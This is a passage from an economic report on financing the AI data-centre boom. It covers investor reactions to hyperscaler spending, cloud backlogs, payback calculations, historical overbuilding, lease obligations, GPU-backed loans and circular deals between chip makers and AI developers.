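| 50 | 4% | 833 |

If investors lower their growth forecast from 4% to 3%, the company loses a seventh of its value. Managers can halve next year's cash flow to build data centres without lowering the share price, as long as investors believe growth will rise from 4% to 7%. If they don't, the share price halves. No company grows by 7% a year forever, so analysts usually assume fast growth for some years and slower growth afterwards. Their valuations are still just as sensitive to the growth they expect.

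Managers have good reasons to care about the share price. Technology companies pay executives and many engineers partly in shares, and a company with a high share price can raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller stake.

Cloud companies tell investors that they can't grow without building more data centres. By May 2026, Google Cloud, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had all said that customers wanted more than their data centres could supply (Evans, 2026, *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2 Trillion*). An investor who believes this will expect a spending cut to reduce future revenue. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) adds that technology companies see compute as the main source of competitive advantage in AI, so a company that cuts back may also look as if it has given up on better models.

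No large cloud company has chosen to spend much less, so it is unknown how shareholders would react. The closest case came in October 2026, when late deliveries held Microsoft's quarterly capital spending to $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, and its shares rose.

### How investors reacted to spending plans

Alphabet's results over a year show how investors' attitudes changed. The table draws on Stocktwits' *Alphabet Crushes Q3* (2025), Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic May Account for 40% of Alphabet's $462B Cloud Backlog* (2026), Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026), Pichai's remarks on the July earnings call, and Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

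| Results published | Cloud revenue growth | Spending news | Quarterly free cash flow ($ billion) | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 34% | Plan for 2025 raised from $85 billion to $91–93 billion | – | Rose |
| April 2026 | – | – | – | Company value reached about $4.6 trillion |
| July 2026 | 82% | Plan for 2026 raised | −5.9 | Dipped |
| October 2026 | 103% | $51.4 billion spent in the quarter | −9.1 | Fell almost 13% |

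Cloud growth sped up while investors' reaction got worse, so they were not simply rewarding growth in AI sales. The October fall erased more than $500 billion of Alphabet's value, about two and a half times its 2026 capital budget, so investors must have lowered their expectations for the years after 2026 too.

Spending was only part of the cause. Google's search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% and 17% in the previous two quarters, and analysts had expected 15%. Some investors feared that AI was taking business from search. Alphabet also had an $8.7 billion paper loss on shares it owns in other companies. Earnings per share fell from $2.87 to $2.12, but would have been $2.67 without that loss.

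Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, attributed the fall to cash. Alphabet had sold $84.8 billion of shares in June, and Lango wrote that it was now paying for data centres with shareholders' money instead of its own. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), or about $169 billion a year at that rate. Gerut puts its expected capital spending for 2027 at $300 billion. Unless its cash from operations grows, Alphabet will need about $131 billion from other sources to cover that spending.

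The other large buyers reported results in the same two weeks. The figures come from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) and *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026).

| Company | Results against forecasts | Free cash flow | Spending news | First share-price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Better | Positive | Less than expected in the quarter | Up about 4% |
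| Meta | Better | Negative | Plan raised | Down about 3% |
| Amazon | Worse | −$42.4 billion over a year | Plan kept at $220 billion | Down about 7% |

Amazon's free cash flow had been $14.8 billion in the previous twelve months. Four companies are too few to separate the effects of spending, cash and profits, but Meta's shares fell 3% even though the company beat forecasts. This suggests that investors moderately dislike higher spending, and that they reacted much more strongly at Alphabet and Amazon because other parts of those businesses had weakened too.

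On Friday 30 October the fall spread to the whole sector. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Intel's weak forecast for the end of the year contributed to the fall. Four of the five biggest spenders, counting SpaceX, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft, the exception, generated nearly $183 billion of cash from operations in its latest fiscal year.

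### Why shareholders find it hard to stop the spending

*Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all said that week that they would keep building. They made those plans before the worst of the sell-off, so their next results will be a better test of whether a falling share price changes their minds.

A lower share price does little by itself to limit a very rich company's spending. When Alphabet was worth about $3.85 trillion, it would have given up about 2.2% of the company by selling $84.8 billion of new shares. After the 13% fall, it would give up about 2.5%. A neocloud that depends on new money each year has much more to lose from a fall of that size.

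Shareholders can also vote to replace the directors, but at some companies the founders hold most of the votes. These companies issue some shares with one vote and others, which the founders keep, with ten. If founders own a fraction f of all shares and theirs are the only ones with ten votes,

founders' share of votes = 10f ÷ (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes, and 13% gives 60%. Mark Zuckerberg has close to 13% of Meta's shares and 60% of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes together. Other shareholders can sell or complain, but they can't force either company to cut its budget.

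Anthropic's new shareholders also have little power. Its prospectus sets up five classes of stock (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*). Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of the board and one share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

Hoffman (2026) argues in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* that shareholders are likely to be the ones who rein in spending. They could do so more easily at Amazon and Microsoft, where each share has one vote, than at Alphabet and Meta, which their founders control. But Amazon and Microsoft together plan to spend $390 billion in 2026, more than Alphabet and Meta. Founder control therefore can't explain why the boom began, although it could let Alphabet and Meta keep spending for longer if most shareholders opposed it.

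### Signed orders as a justification

Managers who want to reassure shareholders point to their backlog, the value of signed contracts for services the company has yet to deliver. This is also called the remaining performance obligation. A backlog suggests that customers are already waiting for the new data centres. The supplier has to build them to collect the money, so each large order leads to more capital spending.

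Backlogs became a selling point after Oracle reported a big jump in its backlog in September 2025. S&P Global (2025) observed that Amazon, Microsoft and Google then seemed eager to advertise theirs. The table's figures come from Stocktwits and Tech Jacks Solutions (for Google), Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, an early 2026 count by Cloud Wars, Evans's *Explosive AI Demand Pushes Hyperscaler Backlog to $2.1 Trillion* (2026), and Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026).

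| Backlog ($ billion) | September 2025 | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 392 | 625 | – |
| Oracle | – | 523 | 664 |
| Amazon's cloud business | – | 244 | 364 |
| Google Cloud | 155 | 240 | 462 |

Each of the largest jumps in backlog could come almost entirely from one customer. Microsoft's backlog rose by $233 billion in the months after OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Google's rose by $222 billion around the time Anthropic made a $200 billion commitment.

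OpenAI and Anthropic together account for more than half of the $2 trillion in backlogs at the big cloud companies, according to a report by The Information quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. An unsigned post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts their share at 49% of Microsoft's backlog, 51% of Amazon's and 43% of Google's, and OpenAI's share of Oracle's at 54%. The post is a weak source, but contract records give similar results. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion of AI contracts at Oracle, all from OpenAI, which equals 45% of Oracle's backlog at a later date.

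The estimate that Anthropic accounts for more than 40% of Google's backlog could be too high. Tech Jacks Solutions and others get it by dividing Anthropic's reported $200 billion by the $462 billion backlog. Anthropic's prospectus lists only $121.3 billion as guaranteed to Google, which would be 26%.

Suppliers' share prices now react to news about OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. None of these suppliers published anything about OpenAI that day. OpenAI hadn't lost any sales. Investors had raised its figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud companies.

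OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed contracts worth up to $1.4 trillion, about twelve years of their combined revenue at the autumn 2026 rate. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein still sees little near-term risk to the large cloud companies' contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies focused on renting out compute could suffer more if the shortage eases, because they borrow at high rates and need continued demand for leased capacity. Cape Fear Advisors gives the extreme example of Nscale, whose largest commitment from an AI developer equals 3,133 times its yearly revenue.

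Investors no longer seem to treat a backlog as proof of future profit. Oracle's shares fell 34.4% between the start of the year and 12 November, although its backlog had grown to $664 billion.

### How much revenue $800 billion has to earn

A payback test calculates how much revenue a year's capital spending has to bring in. A useful round number for that spending is $800 billion. This is close to the data company FactSet's July estimate of what hyperscalers would spend in 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

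Suppose that 60% goes on equipment that lasts five years, 40% goes on buildings that last twenty, and investors want a 10% return. In the first year,

revenue needed = equipment ÷ 5 + buildings ÷ 20 + 10% × total cost

The equipment costs $480 billion, or $96 billion a year in depreciation, and the buildings cost $320 billion, or $16 billion a year. With $112 billion in total depreciation and an $80 billion return, the owners need $192 billion a year in revenue, plus enough to cover power and staff. At Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the $800 billion would pay for 16 GW. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $11 billion a year if the equipment ran at full power.

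| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in the first year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 192 |
| Equipment lasts six years | 176 |
| Equipment lasts three years | 256 |
| Investors want 15% | 232 |
| Half on equipment, half on assets lasting fifteen years | 187 |

The last row is close to Microsoft's split in the quarter ending September 2025, when about half of its spending went on processors and half on assets that should last fifteen years or more (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

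The requirement falls after the first year, to $181 billion in the second, because the owners need a return only on the part of the cost they have not yet recovered. Equal yearly payments, calculated with the capital recovery factor used earlier for a single chip, would be $164 billion in each of the first five years.

But the companies will spend again next year. If they spent $800 billion every year, they would need $192 billion of revenue in the first year of operation, $373 billion in the second and $848 billion in the fifth. The first-year figure also leaves out everything they bought before 2026.

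Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter and OpenAI's at nearly $50 billion. Even if they paid every dollar to the owners of the data centres, their combined $118 billion would be only about three fifths of the $192 billion. If OpenAI counted its sales the way Anthropic does, the total would be nearer $138 billion.

AI developers can't spend all their revenue on compute. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on it in the third quarter. At that rate, developers would need about $331 billion in revenue to pay $192 billion for compute, nearly three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning. Their combined revenue could triple within a year or two if it grew at Anthropic's recent pace, although Anthropic's growth has slowed.

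This comparison is too harsh in one way, because developers are not the only source of income. Businesses also rent AI chips directly, and Meta uses its data centres to improve advertising.

Cloud revenue gives a more favourable picture. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion in a year, an increase of $62 billion a year. By the payback test, Alphabet's entire $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 needs to earn $48 billion in its first year. Cloud revenue grew by more than that, but Google must pay for staff and power out of the increase, and much of it may come from Anthropic. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business and CoreWeave together added another $25 billion a year. Cloud revenue can't be added to the developers' revenue, because a dollar that a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic then pays Google would be counted twice.

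### Cahn's $600 billion question

In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), the investor David Cahn asked whether AI revenue would cover the cost of chips. He started from Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled that to $300 billion, because chips are about half the cost of running a data centre. The companies that rent the compute also need to earn a profit, and at a gross margin of 50% they would have to sell $600 billion of services. Cahn generously assumed that the industry might earn $100 billion a year from AI, which left a gap of $500 billion.

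Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026. Applied to those sales, the same method gives a revenue requirement of about $1.7 trillion, so the gap in dollars has grown. But the requirement has shrunk relative to the leading developers' revenue. In mid-2024 it was more than 100 times OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $3.4 billion, and it is now about fifteen times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

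Cahn's figure is much larger than the $192 billion because it counts the revenue one year's chips must bring in over their whole lives and includes the profit of the companies that use them. Both methods estimate how much revenue the spending needs, but they can't predict whether customers will pay it.

### Overbuilding, as with railways and telecoms

Investors have overpaid for useful technology before. In the 1840s British investors put large sums into railways, but companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, although the country kept the track. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Several planned for the same customers, and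 new equipment let each fibre carry much more data. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

People who expect AI to follow this pattern can point to similar signs. Much of the demand in the backlogs comes from two developers that compete for the same customers, and the companies building the capacity no longer cover the cost from their own cash. AI data centres could also leave less behind than railways or fibre did. Unused fibre was still valuable ten years later, but under the payback assumptions, 60% of spending on an AI data centre goes on equipment that lasts five years. The buildings and power connections would survive.

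The telecoms comparison is weaker for current use, because much of the fibre carried nothing when the companies failed, whereas Oracle reported that its GPUs were 97.9% in use in its quarter to August 2026. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher, and CoreWeave's prices for its older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Those prices should have fallen if companies had already built too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* found that new data centres pay back quickly, but still warned of medium-term risk because future demand is uncertain.

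Under this second interpretation, the industry has built too little and companies are losing sales every month. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described the company as "largely sold out through 2027". According to the television presenter Jim Cramer, Intrator said demand for 2027 was ten times what CoreWeave could supply. That figure may exaggerate the shortage, because a customer who can't find chips will ask several providers for the same capacity, and each provider will count the request.

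The two readings can both be right at different times. High rents in late 2026 are good evidence that customers wanted more compute than existed then, but poor evidence about demand in 2028, when the data centres companies are ordering now will be open. Fibre investors also saw traffic grow strongly while they were building. The outcome depends largely on whether the developers' revenue keeps rising about as fast as the payments they have promised.

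### Smaller forecasts and sold-out capacity

On 11 November 2026 Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that spending on data centres by 2030 might be $3–4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion she had been projecting. In the same week, however, CoreWeave's report that its compute was sold out set off a rally in the shares of AI cloud companies.

Link was talking about years of future building, while CoreWeave was selling capacity that exists or will open soon. If $7 trillion covers about four years, that is about $1.7 trillion a year. Link's new, lower forecast is between $750 billion and $1 trillion a year, roughly the level of 2026, which implies that spending will level off. Some banks still expected AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

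Spending can also fall short of a forecast because construction is too slow. Giordano Albertazzi, chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, named power, permits and skilled labour as the limits. Microsoft's small cut to its 2026 plan had a similar cause. Slow construction keeps existing chips scarce and raises their rents, so an analyst who lowers a forecast for this reason is predicting a longer shortage.

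A forecast can also fall because investors refuse to pay for more or customers want less, rather than because builders can't keep up. Rents would rise if builders were the limit and fall if customer demand were. The first signs of idle servers appeared in late November, but there were too few to settle which was the cause.

Many shareholders would be disappointed even if spending stayed level. A chip maker that investors value for its fast growth could sell as much in 2030 as in 2026 and still see its share price fall sharply. CoreWeave's shares rose 30.8% in the week of its results but were still 23.4% lower than at the start of the year.

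## Debt, chip-maker investments and circular deals

Most of the largest buyers of compute can no longer pay for it with the cash their businesses generate, and Oracle, the neoclouds and the AI developers also rely on outside money. These companies sell bonds and shares, lease equipment that someone else has bought, and borrow against chips. Chip makers increasingly help them get this financing.

### Bonds, share sales and private loans

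A bond is a loan that a company raises from many investors at once. A company that sells $25 billion of bonds at 5% owes $1.25 billion a year in interest, no matter how its AI business does. It could instead raise money by selling new shares, which it wouldn't have to repay, but it would then have to divide future profits among more owners.

The largest buyers raised money through both debt and share sales in the autumn of 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares, and Oracle said it would raise $20 billion from a mix of the two. Elon Musk said SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing.

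Companies can also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of through a bank or the bond market. Apollo and Blackstone run some of the largest. Insurance companies supply much of the money because they want steady payments over many years. These funds will lend against unfamiliar collateral, such as chips, if the interest rate is high enough.

### Leases that do not yet count as debt

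A company that leases a data centre needs much less cash at the start than one that builds it. Under American accounting rules, the lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins, which may be years after the tenant signs. According to *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the rating agency Moody's found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised $969 billion of future lease payments at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not started. The $662 billion equalled 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it.

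Moody's also examined guarantees. Landlords used to sign tenants for 10 to 15 years, but AI equipment lasts only four to six, so hyperscalers want shorter leases with options to renew. To persuade the landlord, the tenant often promises to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount:

payment on leaving = guaranteed value − market value

Meta signed leases with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion and guaranteed the buildings' value up to $28 billion. If it left when the buildings were worth $18 billion, it would owe $10 billion. Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged a payment "not probable". A company must count a renewal period as debt only if renewal is "reasonably certain", a chance of more than about 70%. A company that thinks renewal is likely but below that threshold can therefore leave both the renewal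 and the guarantee out of its liabilities.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei later calculated a larger total, according to ServerNews' *Американские ИИ-гиганты задолжали гораздо больше, чем отражено в их отчётности* (2026). By July 2026 the same five companies had $1.65 trillion of obligations off their balance sheets, eight times as much as four years earlier, and $1.35 trillion on them. Unlike Moody's, Nikkei counted chips and servers that the companies had ordered under long-term contracts but not received, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Meta had $420 billion of the off-balance-sheet obligations, three times the debt on its balance sheet, and Oracle had $273.3 billion.

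The companies disclose these debts in notes to their accounts, so calling them hidden goes too far. David Gonzales of Moody's told Fortune that the companies had not avoided a liability, since they had not yet received the services they would be paying for. Adding the totals to developers' commitments would count some buildings twice, because Oracle leases data centres from other companies to serve OpenAI.

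### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave took out the first very large loan of this kind in August 2023. It borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by Blackstone and the investment fund Magnetar, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay published by the venture capital firm Wing. CoreWeave put the chips and its customers' contracts into a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, that lenders could take over even if CoreWeave went bankrupt. Lenders reportedly advanced about 70% of the equipment's cost, so the vehicle must have held more than $3 billion of H100 servers.

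Lenders now look mainly at the borrower's customers. CoreWeave's loans show this because the borrower and the kind of hardware stayed roughly the same while the customer contracts changed.

| CoreWeave loan | Customers behind it | Interest above the benchmark rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A large company with a strong credit rating | about 6–8.7 (estimate) |
| March 2026 | One hyperscaler | 2.25 |
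| Later in 2026 | Two customers with weaker ratings | 4.5 |
| Later in 2026 | Customers on three-year contracts | 5.5 |

A small neocloud with no creditworthy customer still pays eight or nine percentage points above the benchmark rate to borrow. Lambda, which has such customers, borrowed $1.0 billion in October 2026 at a fixed 6.78% to buy servers for two of them, according to *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

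The credit news service 9fin reported that lenders also want CoreWeave to repay everything before the chips lose their value. Data Gravity searched one of CoreWeave's newest loan agreements for terms such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "advance rate" and found none. A lender that had to sell the chips would have little price data to rely on, because the broadest public record of used-GPU sales covers only $26.3 million of transactions over three years.

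Lenders could also have trouble taking over a working cluster. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, Musk's AI company, that lets lenders run its 200,000-GPU cluster and rent it out until they recover their money. But McNulty points out that the cluster's value depends partly on the engineers who keep it running, and the lenders would have no claim on them. Lenders to SpaceX worried that the company might put its chips in orbit, where nobody could repossess them, according to *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026).

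### Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip lease

In June 2026 lenders agreed to finance more than 1 GW of Google-designed TPUs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the deal works. A special-purpose vehicle borrows the money and buys the racks from Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs. It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk is never much more than the value of the equipment they could seize.

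The debt has two main layers. Senior lenders put up $30 billion and have first claim on the rent and the racks. Junior lenders put up $4.5 billion and get paid afterwards. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, instead says Broadcom would cover the senior lenders' full balance. Broadcom's promise doesn't protect the junior lenders.

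If market rents fall, Anthropic bears the loss first, because its rent is fixed. The lenders and Broadcom lose only if Anthropic also stops paying. The table assumes both happen while all $34.5 billion is outstanding. It uses the $29 billion limit and ignores the owners' stake in the vehicle, which they would lose before the lenders lost anything.

| Racks sell for ($ billion) | Broadcom pays ($ billion) | Senior lenders lose ($ billion) | Junior lenders lose ($ billion) |
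|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

The actual amounts would be smaller, because the lenders pay out in stages and Anthropic repays part of the debt every year. But the racks would probably sell badly in the same conditions that would make Anthropic default.

Most of the senior debt pays 5.75%, and the junior debt pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75% would cost $660 million more in its first year. Epoch AI treats this difference as the upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because senior lenders are also repaid first. At about 6% interest, repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments would take about $8.2 billion a year. That is plausible given Dario Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion a year for a gigawatt, which also covers buildings and power.

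Data centre buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, a neocloud that will supply Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In return for its promise at one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

A second deal followed in October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom again supports the senior portion, about $43.5 billion according to 황's *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (2026). Broadcom has also offered up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. In total, Broadcom's commitments come to as much as $115 billion, roughly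 what it expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. Its true exposure may be lower, because Anthropic could use the notes to pay rent on the same chips.

### Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle

In a circular deal, a supplier gives money or credit to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The best-known example is the letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. The same month, OpenAI said its agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 GW of capacity.

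Nvidia's money could pass through OpenAI to Oracle and back to Nvidia. Nvidia planned to invest $10 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle came to about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, so the investment would cover about nine months' rent on a gigawatt. Oracle has to buy the equipment before it can collect the rent. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion, Jensen Huang's figure, and Nvidia's products make up $30 billion of that, Nvidia would receive three times its investment. At its recent gross margin of 74.8%, about $22 billion of the $30 billion would be gross profit, and Nvidia would also own OpenAI shares. OpenAI was not obliged to spend Nvidia's money at Oracle, but it depended on investors to pay its cloud bills.

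The letter of intent was not binding, and Nvidia warned in its next quarterly report that it might never sign a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI instead announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia, and said it would use 5 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's investment equals $6 billion per gigawatt, or 12% of Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with 20% under the first plan.

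In August, Nvidia announced a loan guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which the developer SB Energy is building. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee would take effect only once financing, land, power and compute purchases were under way. Data Gravity found that the guarantee covers buildings and power connections but not the chips. Nvidia is well placed to judge what its chips will be worth, and it has not promised lenders a price for them under this guarantee.

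The Oracle contract has become a financing problem for Oracle. ServerNews reports that Oracle's off-balance-sheet obligations grew more than thirtyfold in four years, partly through leases for its data-centre project with OpenAI.

Smaller companies have similar arrangements. *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026) describes a loan that lets Lambda serve a contract with Nvidia, its shareholder, supplier and largest customer. Under a wider programme, Nvidia promises neoclouds a minimum income from their chips and takes a share of what they earn above it (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Nvidia wants to depend less on the hyperscalers, several of which now make their own chips, according to *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026).

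### Does supplier money create demand?

A supplier profits from financing a customer as long as

gross margin × extra sales > expected loss on the financing

In the OpenAI example, if the gigawatt would not be built without Nvidia's $10 billion, Nvidia comes out ahead even if it loses the whole investment. If OpenAI would have bought 90% of the equipment anyway, the investment adds only $3 billion in sales and about $2.2 billion in gross profit, so it is worthwhile only if Nvidia expects to lose less than 22% of its money. Defenders and critics of these deals disagree mainly about how much of the sales would have happened anyway.

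Defenders of these deals say demand already exists and supplier credit only brings the purchase forward. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. That revenue had grown more than fivefold by May 2026, so lenders who trusted the forecast were right about the first year. Outside investors put up nearly all the cash in the Anthropic deals, including $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. Customers were using nearly all of Oracle's GPUs, which is hard to explain if suppliers had invented the demand.

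The chip shortage is another point in their favour. While chip production limits sales, if OpenAI did not buy a chip, Nvidia could sell it to another customer. Nvidia's financing therefore helps decide who gets the chips and perhaps raises their price, but it cannot increase the number sold by much. It will be harder to tell whether financing increases sales of chips that arrive in 2028, when factories and data centres now under construction have opened.

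China Daily's *Nvidia funding plan raising some eyebrows* (2026) quotes doubts about whether Nvidia's financing plans reflect genuine demand or prop up its sales. A guarantee costs the supplier almost nothing on the day it signs, and competitors may feel they have to match it. *报道：博通同意向Anthropic提供最高420亿美元贷款* (龙, 2026) reports that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet heavily and Broadcom had to follow. Supplier lending has a bad precedent in Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment that lent its customers billions of dollars in the late 1990s and lost much of it when they failed.

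The other criticism is that the deals make the firms financially dependent on one another. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose one of its largest customers, have to pay out on its guarantees and hold notes worth much less, all at the same time. Data Gravity extends this point to the whole system, in which customers, lenders, insurers and chip makers seem to protect one another but all depend on demand for AI.

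Lenders are more likely to suffer very large losses when their borrowers tend to fail together. For example, ten loans of $10 billion, each with a 5% chance of total loss, lose $5 billion on average whether or not the defaults are related. If the borrowers default independently, the chance of losing at least half the money is about one in 16,000. If they all default together or not at all, there is a 5% chance of losing the full $100 billion. According to 龙, Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co described the financing as a highly concentrated bet on the revenue of two companies.

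The concern about concentrated risk is stronger than the concern about invented demand. Chips are heavily used today, which suggests the demand is real, but that does not spread the risk if demand later falls short of expectations.

### Signs that money is running short

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to limit the leading developers soon. SemiAnalysis wrote in mid-2026 that financing would become one of the biggest obstacles to making large amounts of compute widely available. They could both be right, because Epoch AI was looking at Anthropic, which has strong suppliers behind it, while SemiAnalysis was looking at the wider market.

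By early November, more of the evidence supported SemiAnalysis's view. Ma reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed about $11 billion. The rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. A lending manager at a large European bank said the bank was near its lending limit for the technology sector. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, though he was selling a way around that constraint.

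Meta said it had enough money for its current needs but that it would be prudent to raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Each company that raises money early leaves less for the others, as happens when companies reserve compute.

Nvidia has tried to bring in new lenders. In August it reached preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, and kept an option to guarantee $125 billion (Campbell, *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Pitch*). By October, banks and investors were valuing Nvidia's chips at less than the company did, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

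Musk went further, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). His company competes with those borrowers, and his statement is too strong, since Lambda got a loan earlier the same month. Bank of America's analysts thought capital was still ample for well-rated companies and for projects with a supplier's backing, which leaves borrowers with neither most at risk.

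### How tighter credit raises rents

The advance rate is the share of the chips' cost that lenders will cover. The buyer has to find the rest, so

chips a buyer can afford = own cash ÷ (1 − advance rate)

If lenders advance 80% of the price of chips, a neocloud with $10 billion of its own can buy $50 billion of them. At 70%, the share reported for CoreWeave's 2023 loan, it can buy about $33 billion, and at 50% it can buy $20 billion. A fall from 80% to 50% would therefore cut its purchases by 60%, even if it had signed customers for all the chips.

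Each chip would also cost more to finance, because shareholders want a higher return than lenders. If lenders charge 8% and shareholders want 20%, the average cost of capital rises from 10.4% to 14%. The $50,000 accelerator from the earlier example then has to rent for $2.81 an hour instead of $2.63, or 7% more.

The chips that providers can't finance matter more. Suppose providers own 100,000 chips and plan to add 65,000, which would exactly meet demand at today's rent. If tighter credit lets them add only 50,000, customers want 10% more chips than exist. At the elasticity of 0.25 used earlier, rents have to rise by about 40%, even though demand hasn't changed. Companies that already own chips collect the higher rents, and hyperscalers that can still borrow cheaply gain customers from neoclouds that can't.

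Rents for Nvidia's B200 rose by about a third between early September and early December 2026, while lenders were becoming more cautious. This is weak evidence that tighter credit raises rents, because credit could hardly change the number of working chips within three months, and demand was growing too. Tighter lending in late 2026 would mostly affect rents in 2027 and 2028.

Higher rents would also make chip-backed loans safer and might persuade lenders to return. But the developers who pay those rents also depend on investors. At the price of OpenAI's Oracle contract, the $10 billion that OpenAI cut from its fundraising target would have rented a gigawatt of capacity for nine months. If developers have to give up capacity for lack of money, demand falls along with supply, and rents could rise or fall.

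## Why greater efficiency has not reduced demand for compute

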